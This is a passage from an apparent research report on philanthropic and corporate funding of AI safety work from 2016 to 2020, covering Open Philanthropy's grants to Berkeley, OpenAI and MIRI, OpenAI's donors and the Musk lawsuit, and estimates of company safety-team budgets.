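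Berkeley also received three awards outside CHAI's grants. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts totalling $1,450,016 in October 2017 for a four-year project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. They planned to study how robots misbehave when given a badly specified objective, and each expected to spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar received $1,145,000 over three years in November 2018 to make machine-learning systems more robust and easier to interpret. The third award, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, was $1,111,000 over three years from December 2019 for Jacob Steinhardt's students to work on robustness, learning values and related problems.

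Dragan and Abbeel were also among CHAI's founding investigators, so about $2.6 million of this money went to projects that CHAI professors helped to lead. Counting these two awards as CHAI funding would raise its total from $7.1 million to about $9.7 million. The total for ML-oriented research is the same either way, as long as each award is counted only once.

### Fellowships for students

Open Philanthropy also paid PhD students directly. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* reports about $1,245,000 over five years for seven students, whom it chose from more than 180 applicants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000 for the same class, and the amount depended on future tuition costs and exchange rates. As the programme grew, eight students shared about $2,325,000 in May 2019 (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*), and ten shared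 about $2.3 million in May 2020 (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*).

Whether the fellowship programme counts as safety funding is debatable. Fellows had to be interested in the long-term effects of AI, but had broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable. In the first class, Aditi Raghunathan worked on making systems provably reliable, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely and Ruth Fong on explaining what happens inside neural networks. Noam Brown had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier studied how people learn language. The whole programme counts if funding is classified by its stated purpose, but classifying it by research agenda would require assessing each fellow separately.

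Chris Maddison, a fellow from the 2018 class, is an example of the outcome Open Philanthropy hoped for. He became a professor at the University of Toronto and in December 2020 received a four-year, $520,000 grant for research on understanding and controlling machine-learning systems, according to Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research*. A separate scheme provided about $159,000 in 2018 for two researchers' studies, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*.

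### The subtotal

The last column of the table shows how much of each award falls before the end of 2020 if the money is spread evenly over the award's term, counting from the month of the award (or from July 2017 for Liang's main grant). Awards with no stated term are counted in full.

| Recipient | Award date | Award | Term | Part falling in 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, founding grant | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $4,907,000 |
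| CHAI, supplement | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $117,000 |
| BERI, core support and CHAI | July 2017 | $403,890 | Not stated | $404,000 |
| BERI, engineers for CHAI | January 2019 | $250,000 | Not stated | $250,000 |
| BERI, work with CHAI | November 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | $411,000 |
| CHAI and BERI together | | $7,114,440 | | $6,089,000 |
| Stanford, Liang's planning grant | March 2017 | $25,000 | Not stated | $25,000 |
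| Stanford, Liang | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $1,170,000 |
| Mila | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $2,100,000 |
| Berkeley, Levine and Dragan | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $1,178,000 |
| Berkeley, Abbeel and Tamar | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | 3 years | $827,000 |
| Berkeley, Steinhardt | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 years | $401,000 |
| Toronto, Maddison | December 2020 | $520,000 | 4 years | $11,000 |
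| AI Fellows, 2018 | May 2018 | $1,245,000 | 5 years | $664,000 |
| AI Fellows, 2019 | May 2019 | $2,325,000 | 5 years | $775,000 |
| AI Fellows, 2020 | May 2020 | $2,300,000 | 5 years | $307,000 |
| Scholarships | 2018 | $159,000 | 2 years | $159,000 |
| Other university groups and students together | | $14,017,616 | | $7,617,000 |
| Total | | $21,132,056 | | $13,706,000 |

About a third of the money Open Philanthropy awarded was for work after 2020, mostly because the fellowships were long and the programme grew late in the period. Excluding the fellowships, Open Philanthropy awarded $15.3 million, of which $12.0 million was for work within the period.

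Both totals are minimums. They omit $6,500 that Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for speakers' travel to a safety seminar and, more importantly, its grants to Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded in 2018. Ought studied how to break hard questions into small tasks that people or machine-learning systems could do and check. Open Philanthropy was one of several donors to Ought, which spent about $500,000 in 2018 and $1 million in 2019, and planned to spend $2.5 million in 2020. Even if Open Philanthropy had paid for all of that, it would have added no more than about $4 million to the $13.7 million for work within the period.

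## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and OpenAI's other donors

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, about $9 million more than all its 2016–2020 awards to CHAI, other university groups and students combined. As part of the three-year deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director.

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), OpenAI first approached it about possible funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the partnership. Open Philanthropy then visited OpenAI's office and talked to its own technical advisers, other AI laboratories and safety organisations. It chose general support and a board seat over a grant restricted to safety research, which suggests that it cared more about having a say in how OpenAI was run than about buying a particular amount of research.

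### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy considered industry important, so it wanted to become closely involved with an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution), was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. The company Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge.

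Open Philanthropy expected leading AI laboratories to matter for safety in several ways. If AI progress shifted from universities to companies, technical safety researchers would need companies where they could work effectively. A leading laboratory that took the risks seriously would also make the subject more respectable, and would have a voice in policy if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy therefore considered a close relationship with one of these laboratories among its best ways to increase safety work, both inside the laboratory and elsewhere.

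OpenAI was the more attractive partner partly because its leaders seemed to share Open Philanthropy's values while starting from different assumptions. At its launch, OpenAI stressed the importance of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might either reduce the risks or increase them, for example if someone needed to keep a major breakthrough secure to prevent misuse. OpenAI's later publications were closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, though it expected some in future. Working together was also practical because both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other.

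Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) where there was promising work, for serious analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. He and his colleagues also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute. The grant was not mainly a payment for research, so it is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's researchers would make better use of $30 million than researchers at MIRI or CHAI would.

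Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and thought it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its thinking in full. Its partial explanation was that the risks from AI would deserve disproportionate attention if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, which Karnofsky had given at least a 10% chance. In that case, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend heavily on a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

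It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. A research grant is useful if the problem it addresses turns out to matter, whereas a close relationship with a leading laboratory could be useful in many different futures. This weakens the case for funding any single line of research, whether MIRI's agenda or a professor's project on robust machine learning. The grant went to OpenAI more because of the laboratory's position in the field than because of its methods.

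Open Philanthropy's last consideration was its share of OpenAI's budget. It was often reluctant to provide too much of an organisation's funding, but OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere. It noted that this had been less true of its other grantees working on AI risk.

### The personal ties

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it announced the grant.

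The disclosure matters because the case for the grant drew on technical advice. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its advisers, whom it did not name, to judge that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates. If Amodei and Christiano were among those advisers, they were helping to assess their own employer. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication.

Ties like these have innocent explanations. Very few people combined expertise in machine learning with concern about catastrophic risk, so a funder that wanted good advice would have had trouble avoiding such ties. Amodei and Christiano led OpenAI's safety work, which also made them the people a safety funder would most want to support. Open Philanthropy did consult people outside the two organisations. But its largest grant in the field went to the employer of its leader's housemates, so readers have reason to want more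 evidence for its judgement than they would for an ordinary grant.

### The grant in OpenAI's accounts

The figures below come from OpenAI's tax returns, as reproduced by ProPublica. The last column assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million a year from 2017 through 2019, as scheduled.

| Year | Revenue | Donations | Expenses | Grant as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | – |
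| 2017 | $33.2 million | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |
| 2020 | $3.5 million | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | – |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | – |
| Total | $132.4 million | $133.2 million | $109.2 million | 23% |

OpenAI received $116.7 million in donations over the three years of the grant. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 26% of those donations and also 26% of revenue. Counting the $20 million gift of 2018 in the year it was pledged would change the annual shares to 19% and 33% but not the three-year share. This share is large, but it is consistent with Open Philanthropy's claim that OpenAI did not depend on its funding in the way that CHAI did.

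Siviq's version of OpenAI's 2016 tax return includes a non-cash gift of $3,784,637 and lists "loan balance" as the valuation method. Most likely a lender turned a loan to OpenAI into a gift. The other donations to OpenAI that year total exactly $10 million.

The OpenAI nonprofit also had more money than it was using after OpenAI, L.P. took over much of the work in 2019. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows that the nonprofit held $28.8 million in cash and savings at the start of that year and $19.9 million at the end, after paying out $10.25 million in grants to domestic organisations. About $20 million of the donations from these years was therefore unspent at the end of 2020, though no one can say whose, because donors' money was pooled. Counting the whole $30 million as research spending in the period probably overstates the amount, even if all of that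 research concerned safety.

### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024), replying to a lawsuit by Musk, said the figure came from him. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that sum would make them look hopeless and told them to announce $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

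All donors together gave OpenAI $133.2 million from 2016 to 2021, about 13% of the $1 billion pledged in 2015. A history of the field that counted the full pledge as funding would overstate these donations more than sevenfold. TechCentral.ie reported that Brockman admitted in court in 2026 that he never gave the $100,000 he had promised in 2015 to help attract other donors.

Estimates of Musk's own contribution have varied widely. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*, reported that he donated $100 million. This is very hard to believe, because the nonprofit's tax returns show only $96.9 million from all donors through the end of 2018, the year Musk left. OpenAI said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which is consistent with the total in the returns. The figure that emerged from the trial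 was $38 million, and it can be treated as agreed because Musk's attorney Steven Molo used it in his closing argument (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

Musk gave $38 million, which was 29% of all donations and somewhat more than Open Philanthropy gave. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, about $65 million came from other people and organisations. One of them was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Courthouse News, Altman testified that he had raised millions of dollars early on from Hoffman, Dustin Moskovitz and others. Moskovitz was also one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, so the money Altman attributed to him may have been the $30 million grant. Adding a separate gift from Moskovitz could therefore count the same money twice.

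### What the trial revealed about the shortage of money

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Evidence from the 2026 trial in Oakland helps explain why OpenAI stopped relying on donations.

In early 2017, at about the time of Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI's founders concluded that their goal would take vast amounts of computing power and eventually billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that they considered many alternatives, including a cryptocurrency. By late 2017 they and Musk had agreed to create a for-profit entity but not on who would run it. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the negotiations. Hoffman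 stepped in to cover salaries and operating costs.

Altman gave a similar account under oath. He testified that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get his way, leaving OpenAI with very little time before it ran out of money, according to the Mendocino Voice. The tax returns support this. OpenAI had net assets of $7.1 million at the end of 2017, enough for about seven weeks at its 2018 rate of spending, although it was also waiting for the pledged $20 million. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. He continued to pay the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

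Altman testified that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, when OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and later billions. OpenAI had received nearly $97 million by the end of 2018, close to Altman and Brockman's 2015 goal of $100 million, but the founders were now planning a much more expensive project. Musk told them in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately".

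On 18 May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The case was decided on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI broke any promise to its donors. Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial, and Musk owned a competitor, xAI. Their testimony about who wanted control, and why, therefore deserves more caution than the sums of money, which can be compared with tax returns that OpenAI filed years before the case.

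### Microsoft's investment

After Musk left, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., which could sell shares in its future profits and began operating in 2019. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much its investors could earn, and the nonprofit remained in control of it. Also in 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, as Courthouse News reported. That was 33 times Open Philanthropy's grant and more than seven times all the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit up to 2021. Microsoft's total investment reached $13 billion by 2023.

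A donor to a nonprofit gives money for a charitable purpose and gets no share of any profits. Microsoft, as an investor, received a financial interest in OpenAI, early licences to sell products based on its technology, and access to its intellectual property.

Counting Microsoft's investment as philanthropy for safety would make every other number in the comparison almost irrelevant. Even 1% of it would be $10 million, more than CHAI and BERI together received from Open Philanthropy over the whole period. Some of Microsoft's money presumably paid safety researchers. That spending belongs in an estimate of what OpenAI spent on safety, listed alongside DeepMind's payroll, but it isn't evidence of what philanthropists chose to support.

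Donations and investment are not entirely separate, because donations helped to build the organisation in which Microsoft invested. Brockman told the court that the nonprofit's stake had grown to more than $150 billion, over a thousand times what donors gave. He presented this as a success for the original charitable mission, while Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves and had failed to prioritise safety. The stake was worth far less in 2020, and its later value is not part of the funding for this period.

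### Did the grant speed up AI?

Critics of the grant argue that it helped OpenAI make AI more capable sooner, leaving the world less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy's own reasoning supports this objection, because if OpenAI was likely to be extraordinarily important, speeding it up could do a lot of harm, just as making it safer could do a lot of good. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy discussed the benefits of influence at length but did not discuss this risk.

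The $30 million grant equals about 0.2% of Microsoft's $13 billion, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI's later progress depended on it. The money mattered much more in 2018, when OpenAI spent $51.5 million and ended the year with net assets of only $2.2 million. A $10 million instalment covered about ten weeks of work at a time when OpenAI's largest known donor had stopped giving. Without it, OpenAI might have had to cut back before Microsoft invested. But it seems at least plausible that someone else would have replaced the money, since Hoffman had already filled one gap and Altman was raising money from other donors.

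Open Philanthropy's grant may also have encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, some in safety and others in capabilities. Their work could easily have mattered more than the $30 million, for better or worse. The grant would deserve only part of the credit or blame, because OpenAI had many other attractions, and Amodei and Christiano were working there before Open Philanthropy gave it anything.

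A defender of the grant can concede that it slightly accelerated AI development and still think it worthwhile. Most people concerned with safety would consider it a good result if the grant brought dangerous AI forward by a few days but made a leading laboratory noticeably more careful, and a terrible one if it brought dangerous AI forward by months and changed little inside the company. Both the acceleration and the added caution are possible, but no one has measured either.

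Karnofsky answered the criticism in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable and did not accept that it was a negative force. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

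No one can test his comparison with an imaginary alternative company. DeepMind already existed, and without OpenAI it might have led the field with less competition, or faced a different rival with less interest in safety. His point about early decisions is more useful because it shifts attention to what Open Philanthropy got from its board seat.

### What the board seat bought

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 until autumn 2021, longer than the three years Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight voting directors, and according to OpenAI's tax return, he spent an average of three hours a week on board work. He could not decide much alone, but his vote, unlike the money, kept its value when Microsoft invested, because the nonprofit's board still controlled the company.

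The clearest test of the board seat's influence is the creation of the for-profit company, which the board approved while Karnofsky was a member. A sceptic could conclude that Open Philanthropy's seat did nothing to stop OpenAI from becoming a commercial business. A supporter could reply that OpenAI needed the money, and that a safety-minded director would ask for safeguards like a cap on profits and a controlling nonprofit. Karnofsky's presence on the board is compatible with both accounts, and does not show whether he shaped those terms or merely voted on them.

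Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. By 2021 his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, with her brother Dario. Loeber could not find an exact date for his departure, but established that OpenAI removed him from the list of directors on its website between October and November 2021. This is consistent with OpenAI's tax returns, which list him for 2021 but not for 2022. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 and worked on its safety policy, Fortune (2025) reported.

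Open Philanthropy's influence may have outlasted Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director of OpenAI in September 2021. Loeber infers from this connection and the timing that Karnofsky chose her to replace him, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. The attempt to remove him failed, and she resigned later that year (Hetzner, 2024). If she did owe her seat to the grant, the $30 million had helped to buy a vote on Altman's dismissal.

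That is a harsh test for a grant made six years earlier. In 2017, Open Philanthropy mostly expected less visible benefits: more safety research inside OpenAI, better relationships with leading researchers and a better understanding of the field. Karnofsky's weekly visits could have helped with all three without appearing in any public document. But OpenAI already employed people who wanted to do safety research and had asked for money to support it before anyone offered a board seat, so some of that research would surely have happened anyway.

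Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three-year term, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and whether the two organisations still agreed on the main risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing those risks, or Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

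Open Philanthropy did not commit to publishing these reviews, and its account of the grant describes the plan but reports no result. OpenAI clearly remained a leading laboratory, having released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but the other questions are harder to answer. The tax returns show that Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant on the same terms. The nonprofit received $2.7 million from all its donors in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, far too little to include another $10 million a year.

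## Estimating what companies spent on their own safety teams

OpenAI, DeepMind and Google published no budgets for safety research, so the practical way to estimate their spending is to multiply the number of researchers who worked on safety by the annual cost of employing one. The count should be in full-time equivalents, so that two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The cost should include benefits, office space and computing as well as salary.

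The headcount and the cost per researcher are usually both guesses, and their errors multiply. If a company had 50% more safety researchers than the estimate assumed, and each cost 50% more, it spent 2.25 times the estimate.

### Farquhar's survey of 2017

The best worked example is the AI Impacts survey of February 2017. Its compiler, Seb Farquhar, estimated field-wide spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field had pointed out to him, but excluded near-term AI policy. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had a qualifying programme, though most were very small.

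For nonprofits and universities Farquhar could mostly use published grants and budgets. For companies he talked to some of the researchers, and to people outside industry, about how much time each researcher spent on safety. He then assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. His spreadsheet has these figures for 2016:

| Group | 2016 budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
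| MIRI | $1.75 million | MIRI's published plans |
| DeepMind | $1.0 million | One established researcher and three new hires |
| OpenAI | $0.45 million | Apparently Christiano full time and Amodei half time |
| Google Brain | $0.15 million | About half a researcher, from informal conversations |
| CHAI | $0.05 million | CHAI opened in August |

Google Brain was Google's deep-learning research group, separate from DeepMind at the time. The three companies together spent $1.6 million, about a quarter of the field's total, up from nothing in 2014 and $0.7 million in 2015. CHAI's $50,000 illustrates the gap between awards and spending, since Open Philanthropy had awarded it more than $5.5 million that August.

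The company figures are much less reliable than the one for MIRI, and two of them look too high. Most of DeepMind's new hires arrived at the very end of 2016, so $1.0 million is closer to what the enlarged team would cost in a full year than to what DeepMind spent in 2016. One person working all year and three working for the last two months would make 1.5 full-time equivalents, or $450,000. For 2015, Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $150,000, the cost of half a researcher for a whole year, but OpenAI only launched that December.

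Farquhar acknowledged most of the weaknesses. In the AI Impacts post, he called the industry estimates "very rough" and said that DeepMind had not confirmed the size of its team. His forecast for 2017 was even rougher. It omitted Yoshua Bengio's planned centre in Montreal, and almost a tenth of it was a guess about one organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. He expected safety spending at OpenAI and Google Brain to stay the same in 2017 because no company had publicly promised to expand its team.

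### OpenAI's safety share

According to Siviq, OpenAI spent about $11.2 million in 2016, with $7,056,443 going to pay and benefits and $4,181,233 to everything else. Farquhar's estimate of $450,000 for the safety team is 4% of that total. OpenAI's *Form 990*, its tax return for the year, classes $10,554,876 of the total as programme expenses, which exclude management. The safety team's share of programme expenses was 4.3%.

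The next table shows the share of total expenses if the headcount or the cost was wrong by half.

| Researchers | $150,000 each | $300,000 each | $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 3% | 6% | 9% |

An error of this size in the headcount would be easy to make because the team was so small. If Farquhar had missed one full-time person, the share would rise from 4% to almost 7%. But the highest figure in the table is still below 10%, so OpenAI almost certainly spent the great majority of its 2016 money on things other than safety, as Farquhar defined it. A broader definition could change that conclusion, since counting all work on making systems reliable would produce a larger team from the same list of employees.

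The 2016 share is an unreliable guide to 2017 to 2019, the years Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant covered. OpenAI's pay and benefits more than doubled to $15.8 million in 2017, according to its *Form 990* for that year. If the safety team had still cost $450,000, as Farquhar forecast, its share of OpenAI's expenses would have dropped to 1.6%. To keep the share at 4%, OpenAI would have needed about four safety researchers in 2017 and seven in 2018, at $300,000 each. Such growth is quite believable for a laboratory that was hiring quickly, but nobody published the numbers.

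OpenAI's other costs grew even faster than its payroll. Siviq lists $36.1 million of expenses other than pay for 2018, about 70% of the total, up from 37% in 2016. Much of this was presumably for computing. If safety researchers used as much computing as their colleagues, $300,000 per researcher is far too low for 2018. If other teams used most of it, the safety team's share of OpenAI's spending was smaller than its share of the staff. Anyone who estimates the safety share from headcount alone is assuming that safety researchers cost as much as their colleagues.

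This calculation does not work after 2018, because most of the laboratory's costs had moved to a new company, OpenAI, L.P. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 shows only $615,645 in pay and benefits for 2019 and $881,719 for 2020, so dividing a safety budget by the nonprofit's expenses for those years would give far too high a share.

### Researchers who move to companies

The headcount method is biased when researchers change employers. If a researcher who costs a nonprofit $100,000 a year leaves for a company, where the estimate assumes $300,000, measured safety spending rises by $200,000, even though the researcher may still be working on the same problem. This affected the survey, since several key researchers had left MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017.

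The size of the effect depends on what the nonprofit was paying. Farquhar's estimate of a roughly tenfold increase implies someone who had cost about $30,000 a year, which might fit a student or a researcher on a small grant. It does not fit MIRI, which had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 per fellow. However, that average includes rent, events and administration, most of which MIRI would still pay for after a fellow left, so its saving would be closer to the fellow's salary and benefits.

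Some of the extra money could buy more research. A company can give a safety researcher engineers to work with and far more computing power, and Farquhar acknowledges in a footnote to the AI Impacts post that the same person might be ten times as valuable at DeepMind. But much of the difference is the price of talent. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reports that leading AI scientists could command more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them. Those companies mostly wanted people who could build better AI products, so a safety researcher's pay at DeepMind reflects the commercial value of their skills more than the amount of safety research the money bought.

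Comparisons of effort should therefore use the number of researchers or apply one standard cost to everyone. Dollars are still the right unit for measuring what companies were willing to spend.

### What a DeepMind employee cost

DeepMind's UK accounts can be used to check the $300,000 assumption, although they do not separate the safety team from the rest of the company. DeepMind did not publish its headcount, so each calculation combines staff costs from the accounts with an approximate number of employees.

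| Year | Staff and related costs | Employees | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £398 million | 838 | £475,000 |
| 2019 | £468 million | About 1,000 | £468,000 |
| 2020 | £473 million | Over 1,000 | Up to £473,000 |

The figure of 838 is from LinkedIn, as reported by eFinancialCareers, a recruitment site that calculated a nearly identical £478,000 per head. The other figures for 2018 and 2019 come from the Standard, and those for 2020 from Analytics India Magazine. At the average exchange rate for 2020, about $1.28 to the pound, £473,000 was roughly $600,000, twice what Farquhar had assumed.

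Computing would raise the cost. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) lists administration expenses of £780 million for 2020, covering technical infrastructure as well as staff, or about $1 million for each of 1,000 employees. This is best treated as an upper limit for a safety researcher, because teams that trained the largest systems probably used much more computing than the safety team did.

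The $600,000 figure is also uncertain because it averages highly paid scientists with office staff, and a safety team could have been more senior or more junior than the company as a whole. Reported staff costs also vary sharply from year to year. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) puts staff and related costs at £969 million in 2021 and £595 million in 2022. It is very unlikely that DeepMind doubled its staff in one year and then lost more than a third of them in the next. The directors attribute the fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including share-based pay, and explain that other companies in the Alphabet group, which owns Google, employed the workforce and charged DeepMind for it. Large share awards can therefore make the cost per researcher look much higher in a given year. The figures for 2018 to 2020 are at least consistent with one another, which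 makes $600,000 a reasonable central value for that period.

### Team sizes in 2020

There is less evidence on headcount than on cost. Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016 were three to four researchers at DeepMind and 0.5 to 1.5 each at OpenAI and Google Brain. No comparable public count of the individual teams exists for 2020, so an estimate for that year must rely on indirect evidence.

One way to estimate the size of DeepMind's safety team is to assume that it grew in proportion to the company. DeepMind had about 350 employees in December 2016 and more than 700 a year later, according to Business Insider, and it reached about 1,000 by 2020. Its three or four safety researchers were about 1% of the staff in 2016, and the same share would have been about ten people in 2020. A range of 5 to 20 allows for a team that barely grew and for one that doubled its share of the company.

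The same range of 5 to 20 is a guess for OpenAI, because there is no reliable staff total to scale from. Its safety team is unlikely to have stayed at one or two people, since it included Amodei and Christiano and had the support of a safety-minded director. Google Brain's team is the hardest to estimate, and the range of 1 to 5 is little more than Farquhar's figure with some room for growth.

The State of AI Report (2022), an annual industry review by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, states that its 2021 edition identified fewer than 100 safety researchers at large laboratories. That count is consistent with the three ranges, which total 11 to 45 people, but it is too imprecise to narrow them.

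The upper bound is also uncertain, because Benaich and Hogarth's estimate for 2022 is about 300. Hiring alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase in one year, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher and which laboratories count as large.

### Estimates for 2020 and for the whole period

The table below combines the ranges for team size with the cost per researcher. In the last column, the cost also varies, from Farquhar's $300,000 to the $1 million that includes all of DeepMind's overheads.

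| Company | Assumed team in 2020 | Cost at $600,000 each | Cost at $300,000 to $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $3–12 million | $1.5–20 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $3–12 million | $1.5–20 million |
| Google Brain | 1–5 | $0.6–3 million | $0.3–5 million |
| All three | 11–45 | $6.6–27 million | $3.3–45 million |

The companies almost certainly spent more on safety in 2020 than the $1.6 million that Farquhar estimated for 2016, since even the lowest total for 2020 is twice as large, but the size of the increase is guesswork. Even if every researcher is assumed to cost $600,000, uncertainty about the number of researchers produces a fourfold range, so a reliable list of who was on each team would improve the estimate more than better financial data would. Author lists on safety papers could provide a starting point, but they include collaborators from other teams and omit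 people whose work went unpublished.

A rough total for 2016 to 2020 also requires an assumption about how spending grew between those years. If it began at $1.6 million and grew by the same percentage every year, reaching $6.6 million to $27 million in 2020, the three companies spent between $18 million and $52 million over the five years. Allowing the 2020 cost per researcher to vary as well widens the range to between $12 million and $78 million. The total also depends on when the companies hired, since one that did most of its hiring in 2017 would have spent more than one that waited until 2020, even if both ended with the same team.

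Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant went into the same pool of money that paid OpenAI's safety researchers, so adding the team's full cost to the grant would count some of the money twice.

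## Grants and donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI worked only on AI safety, so its whole budget counts as safety funding, whereas the safety share of OpenAI's budget has to be estimated. MIRI's largest funder over the period was Open Philanthropy, which made four awards of general support totaling $14.6 million, each at a higher annual rate than the one before. The staff who recommended the first award had strong doubts about MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy still held most of those doubts when it made the last award.

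| Award date | Award | Term | Per year | Part falling in 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | $3,750,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | $2,542,000 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | $3,531,000 |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | | $10,323,000 |

With each award spread evenly over its term, more than half of the 2020 award falls after the end of the period.

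Two smaller Open Philanthropy grants are also in MIRI's name. The $150,000 for retraining technical people brings MIRI's total to $14.76 million. Buck Shlegeris managed the retraining programme, and he explains in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that it paid people to study machine learning for three months. The other grant, $100,000 over two years, went to AI Impacts via MIRI, so it is not counted in the total.

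### The review of 2016

MIRI's research topics often didn't fit into any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the right background to judge its work. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an extensive review before deciding on its first grant to MIRI.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and the fifth with reflective reasoning, the problem of how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped write.

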